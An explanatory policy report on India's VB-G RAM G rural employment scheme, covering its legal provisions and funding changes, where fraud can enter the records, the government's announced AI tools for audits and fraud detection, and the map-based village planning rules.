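# AI for planning, audits and fraud detection in India's VB-G RAM G rural jobs scheme

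## How the rural job guarantee works and where money is lost

VB-G RAM G is India's rural job guarantee. The name, shared by the scheme and the Act of Parliament behind it, stands for Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin), roughly "Developed India: Rural Mission for Guaranteed Employment and Livelihood". Each rural household whose adults volunteer for unskilled manual work has a right to 125 days of it a year, on public projects such as ponds, canals and village roads. The scheme replaced MGNREGA, the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act of 2005, on 1 July 2026. One stated aim of the new law is to use artificial intelligence to plan work, audit it and reduce fraud. The software has to work largely from the scheme's own records of who asked for work, who turned up, how much earth they moved and what they earned, and people who steal from the scheme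 have to falsify those same records.

### What MGNREGA guaranteed and what changed

MGNREGA began in February 2006 and covered the whole country from April 2008. It promised each rural household at least 100 days of work a year. A person who asked for work and got none within 15 days could claim an unemployment allowance from the state government. The central government paid for more work when more people asked for it. For example, *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Bhanote, 2026), a note for the think tank PRS Legislative Research, reports that spending rose by 55 per cent in 2020–21, when the pandemic sent migrant workers home to their villages.

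Most households got far fewer than the 100 days of work they were promised. Over the past decade they averaged about 48 days a year. In 2025–26 the average was 43 days, and only 4 per cent of households reached 100, according to a later PRS report summarised in Business Standard's *VB-GRAMG may cost states up to 6 times more than Mgnrega* (2026). Bhanote found that states paid about 8 per cent of the unemployment allowance they owed between 2019 and 2025. The rise from 100 days to 125 will therefore mean little to most households unless officials also open more works.

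The president assented to the new law on 20 December 2025 and the Ministry of Law and Justice published it the next day, according to the Gazette copy, *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025). This accounts for the different dates in other sources. India Code's official text, *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), is dated 20 December, while news reports put the assent on 21 December. In May, the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (PIB), announced that the Act would start on 1 July, in *Historic Operationalisation of the VB–G RAM G Act Across All Rural Areas* (2026). MGNREGA's repeal took effect the same day the Act started.

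The Act also requires each state to pause the scheme for a total of sixty days a year, around sowing and harvest, so that farmers have enough labour. The state must name these periods in advance, and no work under the scheme may start or continue during them. The dates can differ between districts, blocks or even single villages. The remaining 305 days still leave room for the 125 days of work.

The funding rules changed more than anything else. Under MGNREGA the central government paid all unskilled wages, three-quarters of the cost of materials and part of the administration, which together came to around 90 per cent of spending. It now pays 60 per cent in most states and 90 per cent in the north-eastern and Himalayan states, and the states pay the rest. The central government also fixes each state's allocation in advance, and states must cover any spending above it. As a stopgap, the 2026–27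 allocations follow what each state received under MGNREGA in 2024–25. The Sentinel's *Rs 6,266 Crore Allocated to Northeast States Under VB-G RAM G* reports that Assam gets Rs 1,929.70 crore (a crore is ten million) of the initial sum for eight north-eastern states.

Analysts disagree about whether the states can afford this. PRS applied the new rules to the work done in 2025–26 and calculated that the states would have owed around Rs 33,000 crore, about six times the Rs 5,261 crore they spent. At the higher wage rates that states adopted after the central government set a minimum of Rs 300 a day in June 2026, the multiple is about seven. SBI Research, the research arm of the State Bank of India, had called fears of a heavier burden "unfounded" and attributed them to a poor grasp of state finances, according to ThePrint's *Fears that VB-GRAM G will increase financial burden of states ‘unfounded’*.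 A state may well be able to absorb the cost, but if the amount of work stays the same, raising the states' share from roughly a tenth to 40 per cent has to increase the bill in most of them.

The government's explainer, PIB's *Viksit Bharat* (2025), says cost-sharing gives states a stronger reason to prevent misuse. This claim has some merit, because under MGNREGA a state lost none of its own money on a fake labourer's wages, and now it loses 40 paise of every rupee, or the whole rupee once it has passed its allocation. But cost-sharing also gives a state near its limit a reason to record fewer requests for work.

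The central budget for 2026–27 provides Rs 95,692 crore (about 957 billion rupees) for VB-G RAM G. A further Rs 30,000 crore was to cover MGNREGA's commitments until the changeover, News On AIR's *Government says provision of 95,692 crore has been made* (2026) reported. With the states' share, the new scheme's total should exceed Rs 1.51 lakh crore (1.51 trillion rupees). Kamlesh Paswan, the junior minister for rural development, gave Parliament that figure in July, according to Prokerala's *Wages credited directly under VB-G RAM G scheme* (2026).

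### One job, from registration to wage

In the government's brief account of what went wrong under MGNREGA, PIB wrote that monitors in several states had found works missing on the ground, spending that did not match physical progress, machines doing jobs meant for labourers, and frequent bypassing of digital attendance. PIB did not quantify any of these faults. SBI Research put the number of households that lost employment at 1.22 crore a year, but it blamed inefficiency and structural weakness as well as misappropriation, so the figure can't be used to measure fraud. Following a single job through its paperwork shows where these faults can occur, as well as others PIB did not list, such as invented workers and cuts from wages.

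A household that wants work first registers with the gram panchayat, the elected village council, which makes whatever enquiry it thinks fit and has 15 days to issue a Gramin Rozgar Guarantee Card (called the job card under MGNREGA). The card lists the adult members with their photographs, a bank or post office account number and, if they have them, their numbers in Aadhaar, the national identity database. The council controls this register, and a false entry in it creates an invented worker, who may be fictitious, someone who has died or moved away, or a real villager who doesn't know the card exists. To collect money through a false entry, the people behind the fraud also need an account from which an accomplice can withdraw it.

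Any adult on the card can then apply for work, normally for at least six days at a stretch. They can apply aloud or in writing, to the council, to the Programme Officer or through a digital platform. The Programme Officer is the state's official for the block, a group of village councils, and has to match requests to works across the block. The applicant should get a dated receipt, because the date starts the 15-day clock for the unemployment allowance. Whoever keeps the record of requests can enter them for people who never made any, or leave out real ones. Leaving out a real request takes no money from the treasury but deprives the household of both the work and the allowance. Not every omission is deliberate. Bhanote cites the government's Economic Survey for 2023–24, which linked late or missing entries to weak administrative capacity in the states.

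The pond itself needs approval. The council must include it in the village development plan, called the Viksit Gram Panchayat Plan, and the gram sabha, the assembly of all the village's voters, must approve the plan. The pond also needs a technical estimate from an authority empowered by the state, and then a sanction, which the Programme Officer gives for village works. In October 2026 the government listed 375 permitted kinds of work, including irrigation structures, cold storage and flood protection, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Notifies 375 Permissible Works Under VB-G RAM G* (2026).

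At this stage a work that exists only on paper, such as a pond nobody dug, can get an estimate, a sanction and eventually bills. An existing pond can also be funded twice, either under its old name and a new one, or by the job scheme and another department's programme. To prevent such duplicates, the Act requires a single digital register of rural public works, whichever scheme paid for them. Money can also be lost on materials, which may account for up to 40 per cent of the cost of works across a district. A padded estimate leaves room for bills for cement that nobody delivered.

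Once the pond is sanctioned, the Programme Officer gives the council a muster roll, the attendance sheet on which wages are based. Under the Act, each roll has its own computer-generated number and lists the people who asked for work or received it. A council functionary or the Programme Officer authenticates the roll, and an authorised person at the site records attendance biometrically every day. That person can mark absent people present or record four days' work as six. This padding is harder to spot than an invented worker because the labourer is real and did some of the work.

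Machines can be used for the same fraud. The Act bans contractors and, "as far as practicable", machines that displace labour. An excavator can dig a pond in a day or two that would take a gang of labourers weeks. If the muster roll lists the gang anyway, the profit is their wages minus the cost of hiring the excavator. An inspector who checks only whether the pond exists won't detect this. But an excavator on site doesn't prove fraud, because where another scheme pays for part of a work, that part may follow the other scheme's rules, which can allow contractors.

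After the muster roll closes, authorised technical staff have three days to measure what the workers dug and record it digitally. The state's schedule of rates then converts the volume into pay. The schedule should let an adult who works an eight-hour day, including an hour's rest, earn the full daily wage. In principle, this makes measurement a check on attendance. Suppose 15 people dig for six days at Rs 300 a day, and the muster roll also lists five invented names. The roll then shows 120 days of labour, worth Rs 36,000, although the real workers worked only 90 days.

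If the engineer overstates the digging by a third, the two records match and the public pays Rs 9,000 for digging that wasn't done. If he measures honestly, the pond is worth only Rs 27,000 in wages. If the group splits its earnings evenly by recorded attendance, each of the twenty names then gets Rs 1,350 instead of Rs 1,800, and the invented five still collect Rs 6,750, which now comes out of the pay of the people who dug. An engineer can also cheat workers by recording less work than they did.

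Bhanote reports that, as of December 2025, average pay was below the notified wage in 20 of 31 states and union territories. Workers in Tamil Nadu got an average of Rs 268 against a notified rate of Rs 336, and those in Rajasthan got Rs 221 against Rs 281. Padded rolls, under-measurement of work, or workers digging less than the schedule expects would each produce a gap like this, so the averages alone don't reveal the cause.

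Payment is the last step. Officials enter the muster roll and the measurements in the computer system, generate a wage list and upload a Fund Transfer Order, the instruction to pay. The money then goes straight to the worker's bank or post office account, according to a PIB question-and-answer note from May 2026. Each state must set a time limit for every stage and name the official or agency responsible for it. If the money arrives more than fifteen days after the muster roll closes, the worker is due compensation of 0.05 per cent of the unpaid wages per day. For six days' work at Rs 300 a day, that is 90 paise a day.

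Direct payment prevents local officials from handling the cash and keeping some of it, but it doesn't control what happens after the money is withdrawn. A supervisor can still demand a share of a worker's wages in exchange for a place on the next muster roll, and a villager who lends his account for fraud can keep a little and hand over the rest. When a supervisor takes a share, every record is accurate because the worker did the work, the engineer measured it and the bank paid her in full. Comparing records won't reveal the supervisor's cut, so someone has to ask the worker about it.

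### Who gains, and how a check can go wrong

An outsider can do very little of this alone. The council holds the register of workers, the muster roll passes through the council and the Programme Officer, and technical staff make the measurements. Faking a pond requires several of them to sign something false, or at least not to check. The people best placed to gain are therefore council heads and their staff, block officials and engineers, along with the suppliers and machine owners who do business with them. This is an inference from who controls which record, and a count of convictions might show a different pattern. Ordinary labourers gain least, and in the pond example they bear the loss.

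Thin staffing makes fraud harder to tell from error. Bhanote cites a 2024 report from the Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which deals with village councils, that found each council secretary looked after 17 councils on average. A secretary with that workload may sign a false muster roll without reading it, and will also make honest mistakes. In a database, a mistyped account number or a work accidentally entered twice can look just like theft.

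Any check on these records can fail in two ways, whether it is done by an engineer with a tape measure, a villager comparing the muster roll with her own memory, or a computer program. A false alarm marks an honest record or a genuine worker as suspect, as when a woman digs all day but is flagged because her attendance photograph is blurred. A missed case is a fraudulent record that passes the check, such as a muster roll with ten invented names on which every entry looks plausible. Making a check stricter usually reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. About six crore households a year got work under MGNREGA between 2017 and 2025, so a check that wrongly flagged one household in a hundred would put six lakh (600,000) households under suspicion every year.

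## What the government announced and what the law authorises

On 22 July 2026, three weeks after the scheme began, Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reported that AI software would look for possible irregularities and analyse trends. It would be a decision-support tool, giving information or warnings to the official who makes the decision, and would not approve or reject projects automatically. The headline described AI as "driving" the work and humans as taking the "final call".

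The headline and summary name no official or document as the source, so it is unclear how binding the promise is. A remark to a reporter would bind nobody, but a line in the ministry's guidelines would at least instruct the officials who run the scheme. The source may have been a minister's answer in Parliament, whose monsoon session had opened two days earlier. If so, a parliamentary committee could press the government to keep its word, though a court would not enforce it. The summary is in the future tense, so it is evidence of a plan and doesn't show that any such AI tool was running in July.

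"Decision support" is a common phrase in Indian government writing about AI. A PIB background paper of February 2026 used it to summarise the national AI strategy of 2018, which foresaw such systems in farming, health care and education. The phrase could cover software as different as a satellite map that marks missing ponds, a list of muster rolls ranked by how suspicious they look, and a spreadsheet that turns a cell red when a total seems too high.

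The assurance is also narrower than the headline because it covers only projects. It leaves open what happens when software flags a worker's attendance record, wages or job card as suspect. Software could therefore hold up a worker's pay even if officials made every decision about ponds and roads.

### From the bill to the later orders

The July report was one of a series of announcements and orders:

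- 13 December 2025: Shivraj Singh Chouhan, the rural development minister, signed the statement explaining the bill. The president assented to the Act a week later.
- May 2026: On 11 May the government set 1 July as the starting date. It also published draft rules that month, according to Rediff's *Centre notifies draft rules for VB-G RAM G rollout* (2026).
- 28 June 2026: Chouhan launched an "AI-enabled" Rural Internal Audit Portal at a national conference in New Delhi.
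- 29 June 2026: At the same conference, he urged the states to strengthen AI-based monitoring.
- 1 July 2026: The Act came into force.
- 22 July 2026: Hindustan Times published its report.
- 24 July 2026: Kamlesh Paswan, the junior minister, told the upper house of Parliament how the ministry tracks wage payments.
- August 2026: The ministry was inviting comments on draft audit rules, with a deadline of 6 September.
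- October 2026: The government listed the permitted kinds of work, and the ministry upgraded the attendance app.
- End of 2026: Each state's six months to issue its own version of the scheme run out.

On 29 June, Chouhan asked states to "strengthen" AI-based monitoring. He was speaking about rural programmes in general at a conference of ministers and officials from 29 states and union territories, according to IANS's *Use AI to improve transparency and delivery of rural schemes* (2026). The word "strengthen" implies that states already have some AI-based monitoring, but IANS names no system and reports no budget or deadline for the states.

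Telangana Today's *Centre launches AI-enabled rural internal audit portal to boost transparency* (2026) reported that the ministry developed the audit portal with the National Informatics Centre, the government's own IT agency. The portal combines audit planning, reporting, compliance and analytics for the ministry's rural programmes. The pilot began in April 2025 and the main modules have worked since October 2025, two months before the new jobs law existed, so the portal can't have begun as a response to that law. Auditors may well use it for the new scheme, though.

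It is less clear how much AI the portal contains. *International eGov Update July 2026* (2026), in the National Informatics Centre's magazine *Informatics*, describes the portal's advanced AI functions as planned. The launch is good evidence that the ministry has working audit software, but weak evidence that AI is finding fraud in the jobs scheme.

In a reply two days after the Hindustan Times report, Paswan described procedures that set time limits for processing wages and information systems that show at which stage payments are waiting, according to Prokerala. This kind of monitoring does not need AI, because a database can do it by comparing dates. For example, a simple rule could flag a payment that has been at the block office for five days when it should have left within three.

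### The two places where the Act mentions AI

The Act's official text on India Code mentions AI twice. The preamble lists "use of Artificial Intelligence for planning, audits and fraud-risk mitigation" among the ways to modernise the scheme, after biometric checks, worksite monitoring by GPS or phone, live dashboards and public disclosure. Schedule I, which sets the minimum features of every state's scheme, repeats the passage almost word for word as one of the "core objectives". AI does not appear in any of the Act's 37 sections or in Schedule II, which covers job cards, applications for work and workers' entitlements.

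Chouhan's statement explaining the bill also does not mention AI. Its paragraph on transparency lists biometric authentication, planning with spatial technology, monitoring by phone and dashboard, and weekly disclosure. It also lists stronger social audits, the public checks in which villagers compare official records with what they can see. The ministry may have seen AI as a minor part of the bill, though a summary of a long bill cannot cover everything.

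Indian judges may consult a law's preamble when a section is ambiguous or to understand what Parliament wanted to achieve, but they don't let it override a section whose meaning is clear. A preamble alone gives officials no powers and imposes no duties. If AI appeared only in the preamble, a villager couldn't go to court to make the ministry use it, and the ministry couldn't rely on the preamble alone to withhold wages because a program had given a muster roll a high fraud score.

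The mention in Schedule I carries more weight, because a schedule is part of the Act. Section 8(3) also requires each state's scheme to "conform to and provide for the minimum features" listed there, so a state that left out the AI objective would arguably be breaking the law.

The paragraph sets an objective but doesn't specify who must use AI, on which records, at what stage or with what safeguards. A state that copied the sentence into its scheme and bought no software would be hard to fault, while another could cite it to justify screening every muster roll it issues.

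AI is the only technology in that sentence with no working provision elsewhere in the Act. The Act has a rule on daily biometric attendance, and the Programme Officer must ensure that every work in the block is geotagged. Section 24 provides for monitoring through phone apps and dashboards, and village councils must hold weekly meetings to disclose works, payments and complaints. The drafters may have wanted to leave room for a technology that changes quickly, or they may have added a fashionable phrase without a particular system in mind.

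The central government could fill this gap without a new Act. Section 31 lets it amend the schedules by notification, which it must then lay before both Houses of Parliament. It could use this power to make AI screening compulsory, or to require that an official check every flag. Section 29 lets it give the states whatever directions it considers necessary for carrying out the Act.

### How AI could enter through rules or guidelines

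Section 24 is the Act's main provision on technology, and AI could fit under any of its five clauses. The examples in this table are possible uses of AI, chosen to show how broadly each clause might apply.

| Clause | What it provides for | An AI use that might fit | How the central government sets the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Biometric authentication of workers, officials and transactions | Matching a worker's face to a stored photograph | It "specifies" them |
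| (b) | Planning with maps and satellite images | Finding existing ponds in an image | It "specifies" them |
| (c) | Monitoring through phone apps and dashboards | Warning about an unusual muster roll | It "specifies" them |
| (d) | Weekly public disclosure | Summarising payments in the local language | It "specifies" them |
| (e) | Stronger social audits and other technology-enabled systems | A separate system that scores works for fraud risk | It "prescribes" them in rules |

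The wording in the last column has practical consequences. The Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules. The ministry must publish a draft before it makes a rule. It must then lay the rule before both Houses of Parliament for thirty sitting days, and the Houses can change or annul it if they agree. The Act doesn't define "specified", so the ministry can probably specify something in a guideline, a circular or a technical standard without publishing a draft.

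The ministry might therefore introduce the same software by either route. Suppose it wants a program that gives every muster roll a suspicion score from 0 to 100. If it sets this up as a new system, clause (e) applies and it needs a rule. If it adds the score as a column on an existing dashboard, it could argue that clause (c) already covers the score, since that clause extends to "other indicators". The public would then have no formal chance to comment on what counts as suspicious.

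Clause (c) arguably should not be read so broadly. If a dashboard could include any kind of software, clause (e) would add little, and courts generally try to give each part of a law some purpose. Courts might also be reluctant to let a circular authorise a system that puts people's wages at risk. The Act has been in force for only five months, and this question appears untested.

Schedule I requires technology-enabled monitoring of works during and after construction, and a "Concurrent Evaluation Mechanism" to provide continuous vigilance. The central government may also use guidelines to design this mechanism. The relevant paragraph of the schedule doesn't mention AI, but a program that compared satellite images of a pond site before and after digging could form part of the mechanism.

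The rules and guidelines reported so far mostly cover matters other than AI. Rediff reported that around the time of the May drafts, the ministry sent the states an interim list of permitted works for comment. It also sent a suggested method for sorting village councils into categories A, B and C, which the states could adapt. Indian Masterminds reported that the ministry had issued guidelines so that states would implement the scheme uniformly. The outlet listed greater transparency through digital systems among the programme's aims.

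PRS Legislative Research's *August 2026* (2026) mentions no provisions on AI in its summary of the draft audit rules, the most likely place for provisions on AI in audits. According to the summary, the draft rules cover annual audits of accounts, social audits in every village council at least once every six months, deadlines for acting on their findings, and a public dashboard. They would also let the Comptroller and Auditor General, India's national auditor, carry out information technology audits, which could examine fraud-screening software.

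No rule or guideline specifically about AI is known, but one may exist in a circular to the states that the press hasn't reported.

Under the Act, a National Level Steering Committee, made up mainly of senior central officials, advises on monitoring systems and digital infrastructure. An opinion piece in The Quint objected that this increases central influence while leaving state and local officials to install the technology, fix it when it fails and meet its requirements. It added that these officials get no specific help with training or money.

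Every clause of section 24 leaves the details to the central government, so the complaint about central influence is well founded. The complaint about support is somewhat overstated. Schedule I requires a dedicated plan for training and digital literacy, and at least a third of the administrative budget must go on staff and other running costs at village level. But the Act sets no budget or deadline for the training plan, so an overstretched council secretary may not get much from it before the first software warnings arrive.

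### Whether the promise of a human decision is binding

The Act already gives decisions about projects to the gram sabha and the Programme Officer. The central and state governments can delegate their powers, but only to officers or, in the central government's case, to a state. Software that rejected a proposed pond on its own would be making a decision that the Act assigns to an official. The July assurance about projects therefore adds little to existing law.

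The safeguards are weaker for attendance, wages and job cards. No clause specifies who decides after software flags one of these records, how quickly, or on what evidence. Some of the Act's ordinary protections help. A job card may be cancelled only if it is a duplicate, if the whole household has permanently moved away, or if all its adult members have died, so a high fraud score isn't a sufficient reason. Wages must be based on measurements by authorised technical staff. But neither protection expressly prevents an official from delaying a payment while a flag is investigated.

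The Act does give computers some tasks. They generate the weekly disclosures and calculate compensation for late wages, although the state must verify the claim before paying. If officials haven't resolved a complaint within fifteen days, the system automatically sends it to the next level. These tasks depend on dates and arithmetic, and none requires judging whether somebody is honest. The Act has no comparable provisions for using computers to identify suspected fraud.

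The central government could make the July promise binding through a rule or an amendment to Schedule I. A state could do the same in its own scheme, which it has to lay before its legislature. A short clause could provide, for example, that nobody loses work, wages or a job card because of a software flag until a named official has checked the facts and recorded a reason. The states' six months are nearly over, and those that haven't yet issued their schemes could include such a clause when they do.

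### What the public knows about the software

The government has said what the AI is for but almost nothing about how it works. This table gives the position, as of early December 2026, on the planning, audit and fraud-detection tools described in July.

| Subject | What is public | What has not come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding possible irregularities and analysing trends | Which tasks come first, and in which states |
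| Supplier | The National Informatics Centre, for the internal audit portal | Who is building the fraud-detection tools |
| Models | The label "AI-enabled" on the portal | What kind of models they are and what they learned from |
| Input data | The records that the scheme must keep, such as attendance, measurements and payments | Which of these records the AI uses |
| Thresholds | Nothing | How suspicious a record must look before the software flags it |
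| Error rates | Nothing | The number of false alarms and missed cases |
| Cost | The budget for the whole scheme | The amount for AI |
| Evaluation | A draft power for the national auditor to conduct IT audits | Any pilot results or independent tests |
| Human review | The assurance about projects | Who checks a flag, and by when |

The ministry may hold some of the missing information internally, or may have published it in a tender that no newspaper reported. Some of it may not exist yet, since a tool still being planned has no error rate and may not have a supplier. The gaps don't prove secrecy, but without this information outsiders cannot judge whether the tools will catch much fraud or how many honest workers they will wrongly flag.

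Schedule I of the VB-G RAM G Act requires the ministry and the state departments to keep their websites up to date under the Right to Information Act and to make all information on the jobs law free to download. Another paragraph opens the scheme's accounts and records to public scrutiny and entitles anyone to copies within three working days of applying. A villager could argue that these records include a list of flagged muster rolls. The ministry could reply that the list is an internal working paper, or rely on the Right to Information Act's exemptions for trade secrets and for material that would impede an investigation.

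The ministry would have a fair case for withholding the software's thresholds and the exact patterns it looks for. If it announced that the software flags any muster roll with more than forty names, a dishonest supervisor would list no more than forty. But disclosing the supplier, the cost or the overall rate of false alarms would do very little to help someone commit fraud.

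## How maps and data shape village plans

The Act lists planning first among its three uses for AI, followed by audits and fraud detection. But the planning methods the government has described in any detail so far consist of maps, arithmetic and fixed percentages. These methods still have a lot of influence over what gets built, because the scheme can pay only for works in a village's Viksit Gram Panchayat Plan.

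The central government released a framework for these plans at the end of June 2026. According to *Centre releases VB G RAM G framework* (Nair, 2026), the framework is meant to replace "wish list" planning, in which a village names the works it would like, with plans based on geospatial data (data tied to places on a map).

### From a map to an approved plan

The council first maps what the village already has, such as ponds, wells, roads and school buildings. Nair reported that councils will use four digital platforms for this mapping and for designing new works. All four are older than the new scheme.

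| Platform | Who is behind it | What it supplies | How it could help with a pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhuvan | ISRO, the space agency | Satellite images and maps of land use | Shows existing water bodies and the land around them |
| Yuktdhara | ISRO and the rural development ministry, which built it for MGNREGA | A workspace on top of Bhuvan for marking proposed works beside geotagged older ones | Shows whether an earlier pond lies close to the new site |
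| India-WRIS | The water ministry | Records of rainfall, rivers, reservoirs and groundwater | Helps estimate how much water the pond could catch |
| PM Gati Shakti | The central government's infrastructure planners | Map layers from many ministries, such as roads, railways and forests | Shows whether a planned highway crosses the site |

The Ministry of Panchayati Raj has a separate mapping tool, Gram Manchitra. Its base maps have a scale of 1:10,000 and come with records of 3.5 million assets in fields such as education, health care, banking and post, according to NIC's *e-Gov Products & Services*. At that scale, a recharge pit two metres wide would be 0.2 millimetres across on the map, so the council will have to add such small structures from its own knowledge.

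Next, the council looks for gaps between what the village has and what it ought to have. The goal, called "saturation" in the Act, is for everyone eligible to get a given facility. If four of a village's five hamlets have an all-weather road, the gap is the road to the fifth. Councils can also consult the Panchayat Advancement Index, which rates them against nine local development goals. The Ministry of Panchayati Raj has launched version 3.0 of the index, according to IANS's *Govt to make Gram Panchayats an effective hub of rural governance* (2026). A council would learn from a low water score that it has a problem, but not which wells run dry.

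The June framework also calls for a village water budget. The *Training Manual for Water Sufficient Panchayats*, an official course for trainers, divides the budget into estimates of the water available, the water people need, and the resulting deficit or surplus. Suppose a village covers 500 hectares and gets 600 millimetres of rain a year, or 3 million cubic metres of water. Most of that evaporates or runs off. If the village can use 15 per cent, it has 450,000 cubic metres. People and livestock need about 55,000 and irrigated crops need 525,000, so the village is 130,000 short. If it can use 20 per cent, it has 600,000 cubic metres and a surplus of 20,000. The usable share is hard to measure, so whether the budget shows a deficit or a surplus can depend on a guess.

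A village with a sound water budget still has to decide what to build. A pond that holds 5,000 cubic metres would have to fill 26 times to close that gap, and growing crops that need less water might be cheaper. The jobs scheme can pay for the pond but not for the change of crops. Some blocks already have experience with water budgeting. *Water Budgeting in Aspirational Blocks* (2025), from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, used data that states shared through a web application called Varuni.

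The council then ranks the possible works. Under the Act, it has to consider the demand for work and the recommendations of the gram sabha and the smaller ward assemblies. Unfinished works take priority over new ones. Beyond that, the Act contains no formula. Software could supply one, for example by ranking ponds by cubic metres stored per rupee. That would favour a big pond beside good farmland over a small one for a remote hamlet, so choosing the formula would be a political decision.

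The ranked plan goes to the gram sabha for approval. The Programme Officer then combines the approved plans into a block plan, adding proposals from the block-level council, and the district combines the block plans. A steering committee under the chief secretary or another very senior official must approve the state plan, and the rural development ministry nominates one member of the committee. All the works then enter a national register, the Viksit Bharat National Rural Infrastructure Stack. Before sanctioning a work, officials must check that it comes from an approved village plan and fits the scheme's themes and the register.

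### Whether any of this is AI

Most of these steps need no AI. A map layer of ponds is a list of ponds with coordinates, and anyone can check a minimum percentage with a calculator. AI usually means software that learns patterns from examples. A model trained on thousands of satellite images in which people have marked the ponds, for instance, can find ponds in new images. Some of the map layers may already rely on this kind of learning, since mapping agencies have long used image classifiers to make land-cover maps. But the council gets a finished map, and these classifiers don't propose works.

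No AI tool is publicly known to propose or rank works for these plans, though a state could be testing one without publicity. The closest documented tool is SabhaSaar, which the Ministry of Panchayati Raj launched in August 2025. It records and summarises gram sabha meetings, according to PIB. This could affect planning indirectly, because a request missing from the summary may never reach the plan. *Enhancing The Quality of Gram Panchayat Development Plan*, a report by a committee the ministry set up to improve village plans, recommends AI for broadcasts to villagers and for circulating agendas. It does not suggest using AI to choose works.

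### The rule on groundwater spending

The most direct limit on a village's choices is a fixed minimum for spending on water works. The rural development ministry first set it under MGNREGA, by amending that law's Schedule I on 23 September 2025, Down To Earth reported. The minimum depends on the Central Ground Water Board's classification of the block, which compares how much groundwater people extract with how much nature replaces. EA Water's *Centre Mandates 65% Nregs Spending on Water Conservation Works* and The Water Digest gave the minimum percentages, and Nair reported much the same ones in the June framework. The last two columns of this table apply the percentages to a village council with Rs 50 lakh (5 million rupees) to spend in a year.

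| Class of block | Groundwater extraction | Minimum share for water works | Water works | Left for anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-exploited | Over 100% | 65% | Rs 32.5 lakh | Rs 17.5 lakh |
| Critical | 90–100% | 65% | Rs 32.5 lakh | Rs 17.5 lakh |
| Semi-critical | 70–90% | 40% | Rs 20 lakh | Rs 30 lakh |
| Safe | 70% or less | 30% | Rs 15 lakh | Rs 35 lakh |

Suppose the village is in an over-exploited block and also needs Rs 10 lakh to finish a road. That leaves only Rs 7.5 lakh for all other new work, from drains to grain stores. For the Rs 32.5 lakh set aside for water, the village can still choose between a pond, a check dam (a low barrier across a stream), canal repairs and tree planting. In a safe block, it can freely choose how to spend 70 per cent of its money and may still spend all of it on water.

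The rule may be looser in practice than the table suggests. EA Water describes the minimum as a share of the cost of works in the block, so it doesn't have to apply to each village separately. Ten villages with Rs 50 lakh each would have to spend Rs 3.25 crore on water between them. If nine spent 70 per cent, the tenth would need to spend only Rs 10 lakh, a fifth of its budget. The Programme Officer is in the best position to arrange this, but a busy official may well hold every village to 65 per cent because it is simpler.

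Relatively few places face the strictest minimum. Peri (2026), in *Andhra's groundwater extraction stood at 31.51 per cent in 2025*, reports that 730 of 6,762 units (10.8 per cent) were over-exploited in the 2025 assessment. Vajiram & Ravi, an exam-coaching firm, quotes an older official count in which 73 per cent of blocks were safe and 127 blocks were saline. The rule appears to set no minimum for saline blocks.

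A block's classification can be wrong for a particular village. A village with dry wells in a safe block can spend more than the required minimum on water works, but a village with a full pond and no road in an over-exploited block can't spend less. More ponds may not save the groundwater either. The training manual warns that one farmer's conservation isn't enough if others keep pumping too much from the same aquifer, the underground layer that holds the water.

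The rule's legal force is also uncertain. The new Act's text on India Code, as it stood on 1 July, contains no groundwater percentages. The Act repealed MGNREGA and its notifications, but preserved actions taken under the old law, including notifications, where they don't conflict with the new one. The ministry could argue that the September notification survives, and a state could reply that it only amended a schedule that no longer exists. This may make little difference in practice, because the Act requires the senior official in each district to ensure that central guidelines are followed.

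### Two different counts of permitted works

Reports differ on how many works a village can choose from. Nair reported 107 in the June framework, including 32 for repair and maintenance. In October the ministry listed 375, compared with 266 under MGNREGA.

The two totals probably cover different things. According to IANS's *Centre expands rural job scheme* (2026), the 375 kinds of work consist of 128 for water, 111 for core infrastructure, 98 for livelihoods and 38 for extreme weather and disasters. The 107 appear in a passage about water in Nair's article, where the examples are groundwater recharge, irrigation, traditional water bodies and local storage. So they were most likely an earlier version of the 128 water works. No official statement confirms this. The 107 could instead have been a short interim list covering every category, but then the ministry would have cut the choice from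 266 works to 107 in June and more than tripled it in October.

The 41 per cent increase in Business Standard's *Centre expands permissible works under VB-G RAM G by 41% over MGNREGA* (2026) is based on the number of entries in a list of permissible works. Hindustan Times' *From ponds, roads to solar lights* (2026) notes that MGNREGA began with eight broad categories. If the ministry lists the construction, repair and maintenance of canals as three works instead of one, the total rises by two but villages gain nothing. Some entries do look new, such as ice stupas (artificial glaciers), and Nitnaware's *New VB-GRAMG framework* (2026) reports that disaster works have their own category. Only the central government can add to the list.

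### Whether data will improve on wish lists

The government's complaint about wish lists is well supported. The Ministry of Panchayati Raj's committee studied the older Gram Panchayat Development Plans, which councils have prepared since 2015–16, and found that councils relied more on impressions than on local data and rushed to finish the plans just before the deadline. A common criticism was that the plans contained too many concrete roads. Even with money reserved for water and sanitation, councils favoured water supply over looking after the land that feeds streams and wells, which the committee considered the greater need. That preference is probably the best argument for the groundwater minimum.

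The Ministry of Panchayati Raj (2023) wrote that most block councils were spending substantial sums on "insignificant activities". This also supports the government's case, although officials may consider some works insignificant that matter to a village, such as a footbridge.

It is less clear that the platforms will fix these problems. The committee blamed them on very weak staffing in most of the country, low participation, and planning teams that show little sign of working. A secretary who looks after 17 councils could now draft a plan from map layers without visiting the village. The plan would look more rigorous than the old wish list but might be no better. PRADAN's *Process Documentation for GPDP* (2025) covers nine of the best-performing councils in Jharkhand, but its opening message says that village planning in general still has "a long way to go" before it performs well.

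The promised single plan is also some way off. The Act puts central, state and local schemes under one planning process, based on the Viksit Gram Panchayat Plan. But in October the Ministry of Panchayati Raj held a national workshop for its own 2026–27 planning campaign, where the minister called for timely Gram Panchayat Development Plans, according to IANS's *Viksit Bharat can be realised only through Viksit Panchayats* (2026). The two ministries may intend to merge the plans, but until they do, an overstretched council could have to write both.

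Maps should help most with spotting duplicate projects. If a council proposes a pond 20 metres from one that another department dug in 2023, a simple distance rule can flag it for an official. The rule would also flag every honest proposal to repair an old pond, and it would miss a duplicate whose coordinates someone had moved by 200 metres. A dry pond may look like a field in a satellite image. No figures have been found on how often the platforms' maps are wrong at village level, so we can't say how many duplicates they would catch.

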